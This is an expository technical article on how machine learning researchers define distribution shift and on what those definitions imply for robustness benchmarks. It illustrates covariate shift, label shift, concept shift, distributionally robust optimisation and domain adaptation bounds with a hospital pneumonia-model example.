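# Defining distribution shift: rival formal definitions and what they mean for robustness benchmarks

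## What it means for a data distribution to shift

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives later, in testing or in use. Such shifts are a common reason why models that did well in development do badly afterwards. Researchers have built many test sets, called robustness benchmarks, to measure the effects of these shifts, but they have not agreed on what counts as a shift. Data that has shifted from the training data is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), which compared detection methods across 14 pairs of English-language datasets, reported agreement that detecting such data is important but "little consensus on the formal definition" of it. The definition matters in practice because it determines what a benchmark score is evidence for.

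### A model moves between hospitals

A model that predicts from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia might be trained on 50,000 X-rays from Hospital A, each with a doctor's diagnosis. The X-ray is the input, X, and the diagnosis is the label, Y. Researchers usually treat the 50,000 pairs as a random sample from a probability distribution over all possible pairs (X, Y), called the training distribution, P. This distribution determines how often each kind of image occurs and how often each kind is diagnosed as pneumonia.

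The developers can't observe P itself. They have only the sample and an account of where it came from, which fits more than one definition of P. P could be hospital A's adult patients in 2025, or it could be everyone who might ever walk into hospital A. A patient who first arrives in 2026 belongs to P only under the second definition.

To judge a model f, the developers need a loss function ℓ(f(X), Y), which scores how bad the prediction f(X) is when the truth is Y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The risk of f on P is its expected loss there:

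R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate. Since P cannot be observed directly, ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developers then test the trained model on X-rays they held back from training. If the error rate on 10,000 held-back X-rays is 5%, the risk on P is very probably within half a percentage point of that.

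This all assumes that future patients also come from P, which is known as the IID ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. Now hospital B installs the model. B has older patients and a different scanner, and its doctors tend to order X-rays at a later stage of illness. Its pairs come from a target distribution, Q, so R(f; Q) is what matters to its patients, and the 5% figure is not an estimate of it. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, gives the similar case of a hospital that replaces an imaging device. She points out that cross-validation, the standard practice of repeatedly holding back part of the available data for testing, will not reveal how well a model performs under a shift that its developer did not foresee and include.

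Makers of robustness benchmarks try to include a distribution shift by taking a training distribution as given and adding one or more labelled test sets from elsewhere. Different teams then compare their models' scores on the same test sets. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) list how makers of image datasets have produced shifts by changing the artistic style, background or camera location, corrupting the images artificially, or using data from another source. They note that most of these datasets cover only one kind of shift.

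In the notation above, a benchmark score estimates R(f; Q₁), where Q₁ is the distribution the benchmark's makers sampled. Hospital B has a different distribution, Q. Using the score to estimate R(f; Q) requires a separate argument about how Q₁ and Q resemble each other.

### The standard definition

Yu and colleagues give the standard definition: a distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between testing and training, so P(X, Y) ≠ Q(X, Y). This definition is reasonable but broad, because almost every pair of real populations satisfies it. Even one hospital's patients differ between January and July, if only because influenza is seasonal. The definition counts a change of season, a new scanner and a move to another continent all as shifts, and does not distinguish the ones that will hurt the model's performance.

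Sontag's lecture slides *Dataset Shift*, from a course on machine learning in healthcare, describe a researcher who trained a model to tell wound-care records from 2013 apart from earlier ones. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. By the standard definition, the distribution had shifted. But this result doesn't show whether a model that predicts slow healing would do worse on the 2013 records, because the researcher's model might have relied on a new form field that had nothing to do with wounds.

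Writers also disagree about which distribution has to differ. *Explanation Shift* (2023) defines new data as OOD when the distribution of the inputs alone has changed, with no mention of labels. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves each application to define "distribution". It also gives a different definition of OOD samples, as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This definition is closer to what hospital B cares about, but it makes an X-ray's status depend on the model and its owner's intentions, so the same image could be OOD for one product and ordinary for another.

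People often apply the term to single cases, which is also awkward because P and Q can differ while producing many of the same images. If both hospitals could easily have taken a given X-ray, the image alone does not show which distribution it came from. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) therefore treats error-free detection as impossible in general when the two distributions overlap. Calling one image "out of distribution" requires an extra rule, such as a threshold on how probable the image is under P. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) warns that different rules pick out different images. A method designed for one rule may fail under another.

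### The label-flipping argument

The deeper gap in the standard definition is that it sets no limit on Q. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows why this is a problem with a short argument about cats and dogs, which works equally well with the pneumonia model.

1. Train any model f on hospital A's data, by any method. Suppose its risk on P is 5%.
2. Construct a target distribution Q with exactly the same images, so that Q(X) = P(X), but with every diagnosis reversed: Q(Y = 1 | X) = 1 − P(Y = 1 | X), where Y = 1 stands for pneumonia.
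3. Each prediction that was right under P is now wrong, and each that was wrong is now right. So R(f; Q) = 1 − R(f; P) = 95%.
4. Steps 2 and 3 used no fact about f. For every model the two risks add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Tossing a coin for each patient achieves 50% on both, and no model can promise better across the pair.

More training data would not help, since it would only give a more accurate estimate of P. Undiagnosed X-rays from the new hospital would not help either, because they look just like the old ones. The same construction works with three or more labels if every label is swapped with another, because the model is then wrong at least as often as it used to be right. Under the inputs-only definition in *Explanation Shift*, the reversed data does not count as OOD, although the model fails on nearly all of it.

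The obvious reply is that no hospital will ever swap the words "pneumonia" and "healthy". That is true, and the argument is not a forecast. What it establishes is that any guarantee about Q needs a premise connecting Q to P, and that training data from P cannot supply the premise. Sontag's slides pose the task of learning from P and doing well on an arbitrary Q under the title "An Impossible Problem", and add that it is not well-posed without further assumptions or information about Q. (Formal impossibility theorems reach similar conclusions for narrower versions of the task.)

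Partial reversals do happen, though. A chart in the same slides marks the 1997 change in the US criteria for diabetes, which lowered the threshold for fasting blood glucose from 140 mg/dL to 126. The label flipped for everyone between the two thresholds. A patient with a reading of 130, for example, was not diabetic by this criterion in 1996 but was in 1998. A model trained on the older records would have kept giving the old label, and inspecting the inputs would not have exposed the problem.

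### Four kinds of out-of-distribution data

In the workshop paper *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticize the standard definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They worry, partly for safety reasons, that researchers' ambiguous use of the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They replace the single term with four: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. The examples below illustrate a plain reading of those names and are not Farquhar and Gal's own.

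**Transformed distributions.** Blurring hospital A's X-rays, or adding the noise of an ageing scanner, changes the images but not the patients or diagnoses. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) formalizes this with a transformation T that maps each input to another input. The error of a model f on the transformed distribution is the probability that f(T(X)) ≠ Y for a pair (X, Y) drawn from P. The set of shifts under study is then a list of permitted Ts. This list must be chosen sensibly, because a T that swapped healthy lungs with diseased ones but kept each diagnosis the same would bring back the label-flipping problem.

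Hospital B is the natural example of a related distribution, with the same task but different patients and a different protocol. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) provides an example outside medicine. It audits a widely used collection of document images sorted into categories such as letter, form and resume, and describes a test set of 1,002 documents from the same categories but a different source. Most of the difficulty is in specifying what "related" means. The label-flipped distribution has the same images as P, so it is closely related to P in one sense but useless in another.

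**Complement distributions.** Suppose a technician uploads an X-ray of a knee to a pneumonia classifier. Neither "pneumonia" nor "no pneumonia" is a sensible answer, so the classifier should flag the image and decline to answer. Error rate on the original labels is therefore the wrong measure. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on its own classes cannot reliably notice such inputs, for example when a cat-dog classifier receives a picture of an airplane.

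Defining out-of-distribution (OOD) data as the complement of in-distribution data also requires an agreed boundary between the two. The RVL-CDIP audit found that several studies had used document types such as receipts as OOD test data, although receipts belong to the collection's "budget" category and business cards to its "resume" category. Some of the data these studies scored as OOD was therefore inside the label set. The researchers could not have known this, because the collection's creators had never published definitions of the categories.

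To create **synthetic distributions**, an investigator writes down the data-generating process and deliberately changes part of it. Yu and colleagues reproduce a small example in which a setting E varies between environments. A cause C is random with mean 0 and variance E²; the outcome Y equals C plus further noise of variance E²; and a by-product S equals Y plus noise of variance 1. A regression of Y on C gives a slope of 1 in every environment. A regression of Y on S gives a slope of 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is about 0.67 when E is 1 and about 0.89 when E is 2. A model that relies on S will therefore be miscalibrated when E changes. With such data the investigator knows exactly what shifted, but not whether any hospital's data shifts in that way.

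A result on one of these four kinds is weak evidence about the others. A model can be unaffected by blur and still label an image of a knee with great confidence. For this reason, Farquhar and Gal also provide a template for researchers to state the scope of the shift their work considers. For the pneumonia model, the scope might be adult patients at other hospitals in the same country, any scanner now on sale, the same diagnostic criteria, and chest images only. A good test result would then not support claims about children, and it would no longer apply if the diagnostic criteria changed. Such a statement is less impressive than "robust to distribution shift", but a reader at hospital B could check it against the hospital's own circumstances.

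### Which targets to allow, and when to say so

Nearly everyone in this literature accepts that Q needs some restriction. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) states that generalisation under shift is impossible without one, and refers to a set of feasible test distributions that the model should handle. Researchers disagree about how to define that set. One approach specifies which part of the distribution may change (the inputs, the labels, or the link between them). Others limit how far Q may be from P, or specify which step in the data-generating process may vary.

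Once the set exists, they must also choose whether a model should perform well on a typical member or meet a bound on the worst one. A worst-case bound can be unhelpful when the set is too broad. If it contains both P and its reversal, as in the label-flipping pair, the best worst-case policy is a coin toss, which is useless to a hospital. If the set is too small, the guarantee may not cover hospital B.

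The other dispute is about when to state the restriction. One view is that researchers should specify what may change, by how much, and what counts as failure before testing, as in a threat model in computer security. Otherwise a score has no stated scope, and people will assume whatever scope they like. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that the standard test sets for OOD detection are "arbitrarily different from training data" and that there is no clear definition of a good test set.

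The rival view is that data from actual hospitals, cameras and countries will contain changes that no one would have thought to list, so the test data, rather than a written definition, should limit which shifts are considered. This approach has its own weakness. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* documents that most published methods for a popular visual question answering benchmark relied on knowing how its makers had built the test split, for instance by answering mostly "yes" where the common answer in training had been "no".

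## Defining shift by which part of the distribution changes

One way to restrict the target distribution Q is to say which part of the training distribution P may change, and to hold the rest fixed. This is the oldest formal approach, and it starts from an identity. Any joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y).

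For the pneumonia model, P(X) is how often each kind of X-ray occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely pneumonia is given the X-ray. In the other split, P(Y) is the share of patients with pneumonia, and P(X | Y) is how often each kind of X-ray occurs among patients with pneumonia, or among those without it.

Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Under **label shift**, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Under **concept shift**, P(Y | X) changes. Unlike the standard definition, the first two include a premise connecting Q to P, because the fixed factor carries over from the old data. The label-flipped hospital is a case of concept shift, so neither allows it.

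### From one term to a taxonomy

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in a 2000 paper to describe cases where the inputs, or covariates, have one density in the observed data and another where the model's predictions will be judged. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, widened the subject to any difference between the joint distributions in training and testing. In its opening chapter, Amos Storkey lists six forms of shift. Two are covariate shift and "prior probability shift", an older name for label shift. The others mostly describe how a difference came about, for example through biased selection of the training sample or a change in measurement.

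Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to settle the vocabulary in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found that researchers had defined covariate shift in contradictory ways. Most held P(Y | X) fixed, but Cieslak and Chawla had used the term for a change in P(Y | X). (Chawla also co-wrote the 2012 paper.) Moreno-Torres and colleagues kept the majority definition but restricted covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the label, and prior probability shift to problems where the label causes the inputs. They also treated biased sampling as a cause of shift, not a type of it.

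Their definition of concept shift is narrower than the one above. Where inputs cause labels, P(Y | X) must change while P(X) stays fixed. Where labels cause inputs, P(X | Y) must change while P(Y) stays fixed. They don't name shifts in which both factors change at once, and say that they "currently consider them impossible to solve".

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

If P(Y | X) is the same in both places, developers can estimate a model's risk at hospital B from hospital A's labelled data. The ratio of the two joint distributions is Q(X) Q(Y | X) / P(X) P(Y | X). The conditional terms cancel, leaving a weight that depends on the input alone:

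R(f; Q) = E[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P and w(X) = Q(X)/P(X).

Suppose 80% of A's patients are under 60, and the model misdiagnoses 2% of them and 12% of the older patients, so its risk on P is 4%. At B, only 40% of patients are under 60. If patients within each age group are alike at the two hospitals, the younger ones get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the older ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimated risk at B is 0.8 × 0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 3 × 12% = 8%. To calculate this, the developers need the ages of B's patients but not their diagnoses.

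Training can use the same weights by minimising (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), but it is less clear whether this helps. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, motivate weighting by the fact that maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a probability model, loses its consistency under covariate shift, meaning that more data no longer brings the fit to the right answer. This happens only if the model is too simple to represent the true P(Y | X). Lecture slides by Tian (2024), *Lecture 3*, give the short argument, which goes back to Shimodaira. For each input x, the true conditional distribution has the lowest expected log loss of any candidate, so if the model can represent it, it is the best answer however often each x occurs.

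Storkey makes the same point with smoking. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but it doesn't change the lung cancer risk of a person who smokes exactly as before. He considers the benefit of weighting computational rather than fundamental, since it lets a straight line fit a curve well in the region that matters but makes the fit terrible elsewhere. Sugiyama, writing in the same book, answers that developers still have to choose between models, and that unweighted cross-validation gives biased estimates for the overly simple candidates they need to rule out. Arthur Gretton, who had worked on methods for estimating the weights, reports that with plenty of data and careful cross-validation the differences were "fairly small, and not always advantageous". He saw more significant benefits when researchers had deliberately picked a simple model. Given the assumption, weights are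 therefore fairly well justified in evaluation, but the case for using them in training depends on the model and the amount of data.

Reweighting works only under the support condition, which requires P(x) to be above zero wherever Q(x) is. If hospital B treats children and hospital A does not, the weight for a child's X-ray involves a division by zero, and no reweighting of adults will produce the error rate for children. An analyst who computes the weighted average anyway will leave the children out, and may get a low error rate even if the model does badly on them.

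The estimate can also be unreliable when a group is rare in A but common in B. If a group makes up 0.1% of A's 50,000 patients and 50% of B's, each of its patients gets a weight of 500, and 50 X-rays carry half of the total weight in the estimate. The definition of covariate shift doesn't limit the size of these weights.

In his comments in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, Shai Ben-David goes further and calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless it comes with a restriction on the possible labelling rules. His example is a fixed rule that labels inputs in one region 1 and inputs in another region 0. If the training data comes only from the first region and the test data only from the second, every training label is 1 and every test label is 0, even though the rule hasn't changed. This example also violates the support condition, but his complaint applies even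 when that condition holds. In a large input space the same point will hardly ever occur in both samples, so knowing that identical inputs keep their labels is of little use. Developers also need a reason to think that *similar* inputs have similar labels, for instance that a linear rule fits well everywhere.

### Estimating the new label frequencies

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months the model predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients, but in January it predicts pneumonia for 5%. They ask what the real rate is, before anyone has checked the new diagnoses. To answer, they assume label shift, reasoning that an outbreak changes how many people are ill but not what the illness looks like.

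A test with only two results shows how the method works. Let X = 1 be a positive result and Y = 1 the disease. In the training data P(Y = 1) = 0.5, perhaps because the developers balanced the classes on purpose. The test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so P(X = 1 | Y = 1) = 0.8 and P(X = 1 | Y = 0) = 0.2. The clinic that installs the model sees positive results in 32% of its patients. If q is the unknown share who are ill there, then

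0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.32,

which gives q = 0.2. The clinic has found its disease rate without a single diagnosis.

Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of labels and any classifier f. From held-out training data they estimate the confusion matrix C, whose entries are the probabilities that f outputs label i when the true label is j. They then record how often f outputs each label on the unlabelled target data, and solve a system of linear equations for the target label frequencies. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, because C describes its mistakes. With the new frequencies, they can weight each training example by Q(y)/P(y) and retrain. After submitting the paper, they learned that the idea had antecedents in epidemiology, one of them from 1966.

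Under the method's own support condition, every label in the target data must also occur in training. The method also needs an invertible C. If f flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate, the share it flags carries no information about q, and the equation has no unique solution. Weak classifiers cause a milder version of this problem. If f flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, an error of one percentage point in the observed share flagged shifts the estimate of q by about 1.7 points. With rates of 55% and 45%, the same error shifts it by 10 points.

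Concept shift allows no general correction of this sort, because the factor the model learned is the one that has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it the hardest type that researchers have tackled. Sometimes developers know the new rule, as with the 1997 change in the glucose threshold for diabetes, and can relabel the old records. Otherwise they need newly labelled data.

### The same change under both factorisations

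In the two-result example, the chance that a patient with a positive test is ill also changes. Out of 100 patients in the training data, 50 are ill. The test is positive for 40 of them and for 10 of the 50 healthy patients, so the probability that a patient with a positive test is ill is 40/50, or 0.8. Out of 100 patients at the clinic, 20 are ill. The test is positive for 16 of them and for 16 of the 80 healthy patients, so the probability is 16/32, or 0.5. Neither the test nor the disease has changed, but a model that still outputs 0.8 at the clinic is badly wrong.

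In the factorisation P(Y) P(X | Y), this is a pure label shift, because only P(Y) has changed. In the factorisation P(X) P(Y | X), both factors have changed, so it is also concept shift if that is defined as a change in P(Y | X). Under the definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the classification depends on the causal direction. If the disease causes the test result, the change is prior probability shift, which the clinic has just corrected with one line of algebra. If the input causes the label, the same change falls in the group that they consider impossible to solve.

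When the input determines the label with certainty, P(Y | X) is always 0 or 1. A change in the disease rate does not change it, so every label shift is also a covariate shift. For tasks where experts nearly always agree on the label, the choice between the two types may therefore matter little.

When labels are uncertain, the choice between assuming label shift and covariate shift matters a good deal, and unlabelled data will not in general settle it. The clinic sees only that positive results have fallen from 50% to 32%. If it assumes label shift, 20% of its patients are ill, and a patient who tests positive has a 0.5 probability of illness. If it assumes covariate shift, the probability of illness stays at 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one, so 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2, or about 39%, of its patients are ill. Both assumptions fit the unlabelled records equally well,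 as do countless others, because the frequency of each input does not constrain its labels.

Unlabelled data can occasionally rule out label shift. If 90% of the clinic's patients tested positive, no mixture of a group that tests positive 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time could produce that rate. Covariate shift is harder to rule out, because it is compatible with any change in the inputs that respects the support condition. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) gives it as an example of a common but "untestable" assumption. The detection test that Lipton and colleagues propose identifies label shift only if no other kind of shift could have happened. A few labels from the clinic would help far more. If doctors followed up 100 positive patients, they would find about 80 ill under one account and about 50 under the other.

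### Using causal direction to choose

Without such labels, researchers often choose between the two assumptions by asking whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the argument for this approach in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They think of nature as producing a cause and then turning it into an effect through a mechanism, P(effect | cause). They assume that this mechanism is independent of how often each cause occurs, so that neither contains information about the other. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too.

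When the input causes the label, a change in P(X) should therefore leave P(Y | X) unchanged, which is covariate shift. Their example is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences. The sequences have different statistics in different species, but the basic splicing mechanism is plausibly stable across evolution. When the label causes the input, a change in P(Y) should leave P(X | Y) unchanged, which is label shift. In handwriting, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

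We can infer from the argument which factor is likely to stay fixed if the cause changes, but not whether the cause changed. When Y causes X, a new distribution of inputs could come from a change in P(Y) or in P(X | Y), and Schölkopf and colleagues need further assumptions to find out which. One sufficient set of assumptions is that the effect equals an invertible function of the cause plus independent Gaussian noise, and that the distribution of the cause meets a technical condition. They also assume throughout that no hidden factor influences both X and Y.

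Their evidence is indirect. If the mechanism is independent of the cause, extra unlabelled inputs should not improve a model that predicts effects from causes, but could improve one that predicts causes from effects. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against other researchers' published results. In regression, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets where they judged the target to be a cause of some of the inputs (p = 0.0156, the smallest value their test can give with seven datasets). They found no significant gain on nine datasets where the inputs were causes (p = 0.65). They sorted these datasets before the analysis, though by their own judgement, and only three of their 26 classification datasets had causes as inputs. The results give some support to the independence assumption, but they don't test the claim about shift, because the comparison was between training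 with and without unlabelled data, not between a training distribution and a different target distribution.

It can also be difficult to decide whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) says that the research began with the hope that classifiers would inherit the stability of causal mechanisms, but the researchers then noticed that classifiers more often predict causes from effects. In the pneumonia example, the direction depends on what the label records. The disease causes the shadow on the X-ray, but the label in hospital A's data is a doctor's diagnosis, and if the doctor made it by looking at the X-ray, the image is a cause of the label. The two readings favour different corrections for the same dataset. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit card fraud as a problem where inputs cause labels, because the user's behaviour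 determines whether there is fraud, though one could equally say that the intention to defraud causes the behaviour. Many medical records contain both causes and effects of the disease. For example, smoking history is a likely cause and a cough is an effect.

### Names that still conflict

Moreno-Torres and colleagues called the inconsistent terminology of 2012 "a disservice to the field", and it remains inconsistent. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) divide shifts into two main types, covariate shift and "Concept/Semantic-shift". They introduce the second as a change in the learned concept "due to emergence of novel classes in the test phase", describe it as a shift "in label space", and give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a fox. Yet their formal definition is that P(Y | X) differs between training and testing, whether or not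 P(X) also changes. The clinic's fall from 0.8 to 0.5 satisfies that definition even though no new class appears.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define three types of shift. Label shift occurs "when the distribution of labels p(y) changes" and p(x | y) stays constant. Concept shift occurs "when the relationship between the features and the labels p(y|x) changes", and their example is two classes merging into one, not a new class appearing. The change in the clinic's patients meets both definitions. Under the 2012 definition it is never concept shift, because P(X) changes in one factorisation and P(X | Y) stays fixed in the other.

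The confusion between "label shift" and a shift "in label space" is the most likely to cause practical harm. A developer who reads that a fox among the cats and dogs is a shift in label space might apply the correction that Lipton and colleagues designed for label shift. Their support condition excludes this case because the training data contains no foxes. The equations would still return frequencies for cats and dogs, with the foxes counted as one or the other.

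## Defining shift by distance from the training data

A second way to restrict Q leaves open which part of the distribution changes and limits how much it changes. The developers choose a measure of distance D between distributions and a radius r. Their uncertainty set U is then every distribution Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r. A shift is any move within this set, and a model's robustness is its worst risk there. Training for that worst risk is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and its objective is

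min over f of [ max over Q in U of R(f; Q) ].

With r = 0 the set contains only P, and the objective is ordinary risk. Researchers often describe DRO as a game in which an adversary picks the worst Q for each model, but the adversary need not be real. DRO is attractive because the developers of the pneumonia model don't need to know whether hospital B differs in its patients, its scanner or its doctors' habits. If B's distribution is within r of A's, the model's risk at B can't exceed the worst risk over the set. How useful this bound is depends on which distributions count as close.

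### Three kinds of uncertainty set

The f-divergences, a common family of distances, compare how often each case occurs under Q and under P. (The formula here uses φ because f denotes the model.) *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) defines the divergence as the average of φ(Q(X, Y)/P(X, Y)) over cases drawn from P, where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. Suppose patients over 80 are 20% of A's patients and 40% of B's, and the hospitals are otherwise alike. The ratio is 2 for the over-80s and 0.75 for everyone else, so the Pearson divergence is 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.25.

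Every Q in such a set meets the support condition, so it is a reweighting of cases that could have occurred at A. The set can include simultaneous changes in age, season and severity, and even some relabelling. If one diagnosis in twenty differs from the usual one for every kind of image, fully reversing the labels gives a KL divergence of about 2.65, so a set with a smaller radius excludes that reversal. But if B's scanner leaves a faint mark in the corner of every image and A's never does, B lies outside the set at any radius.

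A Wasserstein set can include the faint mark even if its radius is small. The type-I Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn P into Q. Adding the mark moves each image only slightly, so the distance is small. Doubling the share of over-80s may produce a much larger distance, because it replaces some X-rays with X-rays of other people, which differ in thousands of pixels. The developers also have to choose how much changing a label adds to the distance. If it added nothing, the label-flipped hospital would be at distance zero.

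The third option is to sort the training cases into named groups, such as age bands, and let only the groups' shares change. The over-80s can then be more common at B than at A, but not sicker, whereas an f-divergence set would allow both. If the groups are the labels themselves, this is label shift with a limit on its size. If developers drop the limit and allow any mixture of the groups, the worst-case risk is the highest risk on any single group.

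### When the worst case depends only on accuracy

Suppose a classifier misdiagnoses 10% of A's patients (P), and Q may be any subpopulation containing at least 20% of them. This caps the ratio Q/P at 5. The worst subpopulation contains all the misdiagnosed patients and an equal number whom the classifier diagnosed correctly, so the worst-case error is 50%.

The calculation depends only on the classifier's average error. A model with average error e has a worst-case error of 5e, up to a maximum of 100%, so an average of 8% becomes 40% and an average of 12% becomes 60%. A benchmark that reported worst-case error over this set would therefore rank models in the same order as ordinary accuracy, except that all models with an average error of 20% or more would tie at 100%.

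This ranking can be wrong for a real hospital. Suppose model 1 errs on 10% of patients in every age group. Model 2 errs on 45% of the over-80s, who are 20% of patients, and on nobody else, so its average error is 9%. The worst-case errors are 50% and 45%, which favours model 2. Yet one permitted Q is a geriatric hospital whose patients all resemble A's over-80s, where model 1 errs on 10% of patients and model 2 on 45%. Model 1's worst-case error of 50% comes from a subpopulation chosen so that the model errs on half of it, and no hospital selects patients that way.

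Hu and colleagues prove that, for f-divergence sets in general, ranking two models by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by average error, except that models tie once their worst-case error reaches 1. Right-or-wrong loss treats all errors alike, so a worst-case Q can give one weight to all the errors and another to all the correct predictions. The worst-case error therefore depends on the model only through its share of errors, which is its average error.

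Developers rarely train on right-or-wrong loss because it is hard to optimise. They use smoother substitutes such as cross-entropy, but this doesn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues show that for a broad class of these substitutes, given full knowledge of P and no limit on the model, DRO has a solution with the same predictions as the best classifier for P. For limited models and finite data, they show that if a model has a single numerical output, as a two-class classifier can, any point where DRO training can settle is also one where ordinary training can settle with a steeper loss, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The steeper loss can make training more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled X-rays, without making the classifier's accuracy more robust. In regression, by contrast, developers usually train and test with the same loss, so a lower worst-case loss can be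 a real gain.

Their remedy for classification is to use named groups. All cases in a group must then rise or fall in frequency by the same factor, so the worst case can't pick out errors one by one. With the Pearson divergence and a small enough radius δ, the worst-case error equals

average error + √δ × (standard deviation of error across the groups),

where each group counts in proportion to its share of P. With two groups, over-80s and everyone else, the standard deviation is 0 for model 1 and 18 percentage points for model 2. If δ = 0.25, which allows the share of over-80s to double, the worst-case errors are 10% and 18%. The ranking now favours model 1.

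Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using the KL divergence with a radius of 0.5 and treating each class as a group. On the "adult" dataset, ordinary training and unrestricted DRO had almost the same average error (15.3% and 15.4%) and the same worst-case error over shifts in the class shares (30.4%). The group version cut the worst-case error to 19.1% but raised the average to 18.7%. Its worst-case error was lower than that of ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets. But they used the same groups and radius for training and evaluation, so the experiment shows that the method achieves its own objective without testing whether the groups match any real shift. They leave the choice of groups to the user and suggest classes, subcategories, or the time and place of data collection.

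Two classifiers of equal accuracy can also differ in their worst-case error over a Wasserstein set. A correct prediction becomes an error when the image crosses the classifier's decision boundary, and moving an image across from far away uses more of the movement the set allows. A classifier with many images close to its boundary therefore has a higher worst-case error. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) gives guarantees in terms of this distance to the boundary, called the margin. It aims to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error.

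The worst-case Q also depends on the loss. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, imagine an emergency room with a limited supply of some treatment. One type of patient has outcomes that are hard to predict but almost never needs the treatment. The other type is easier to predict but varies widely in need. If the loss is prediction error, the worst shift brings more patients of the first type, even though almost any decision about them is fine. If the loss measures how well the treatment is allocated, a shift toward the second type may be worse. On real data, Ren and colleagues found that the worst shifts under one measure often differed substantially from those under another.

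### A bound on the target error

Hospital B may have plenty of X-rays but no diagnoses yet. For this situation Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound on the error of any two-class model h from a class H, such as all linear classifiers. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow, it is

R(h; Q) ≤ R(h; P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ,

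where R is the error rate. To find ½ d(P, Q), take any two models in H, and compare how often they disagree at A with how often they disagree at B. The largest gap over all such pairs is ½ d. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model. This is the model h* in H for which the sum of the errors at A and B is lowest, and λ is that sum.

The proof uses h* as a go-between:

1. The error of h at B is at most the error of h* at B plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there.
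2. By the definition of d, they disagree at B at most ½ d more often than at A.
3. At A, they can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most R(h; P) + R(h*; P).
4. Adding these up gives R(h; P) + ½ d + λ, since λ = R(h*; P) + R(h*; Q).

Ben-David and colleagues define distance through the model class H because nobody can accurately estimate a simpler measure, which compares the two distributions on every possible set of inputs, from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The simpler measure also counts differences that don't affect any model in H. The class-based distance can be estimated from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell A's images from B's, much as the researcher in Sontag's slides did with wound-care records. But this classifier must come from a family built from H, so a new form field counts only if it affects where models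 in H disagree.

The developers can therefore estimate the first two terms, but not λ. λ includes the error of h* at B, and they need B's diagnoses both to identify h* and to measure that error. In the label-flipping example, d = 0 and λ = 1, so a model with a 5% error at A gets a bound of 105%, which is correct but useless. A developer who assumed λ was negligible would have promised an error of at most 5%.

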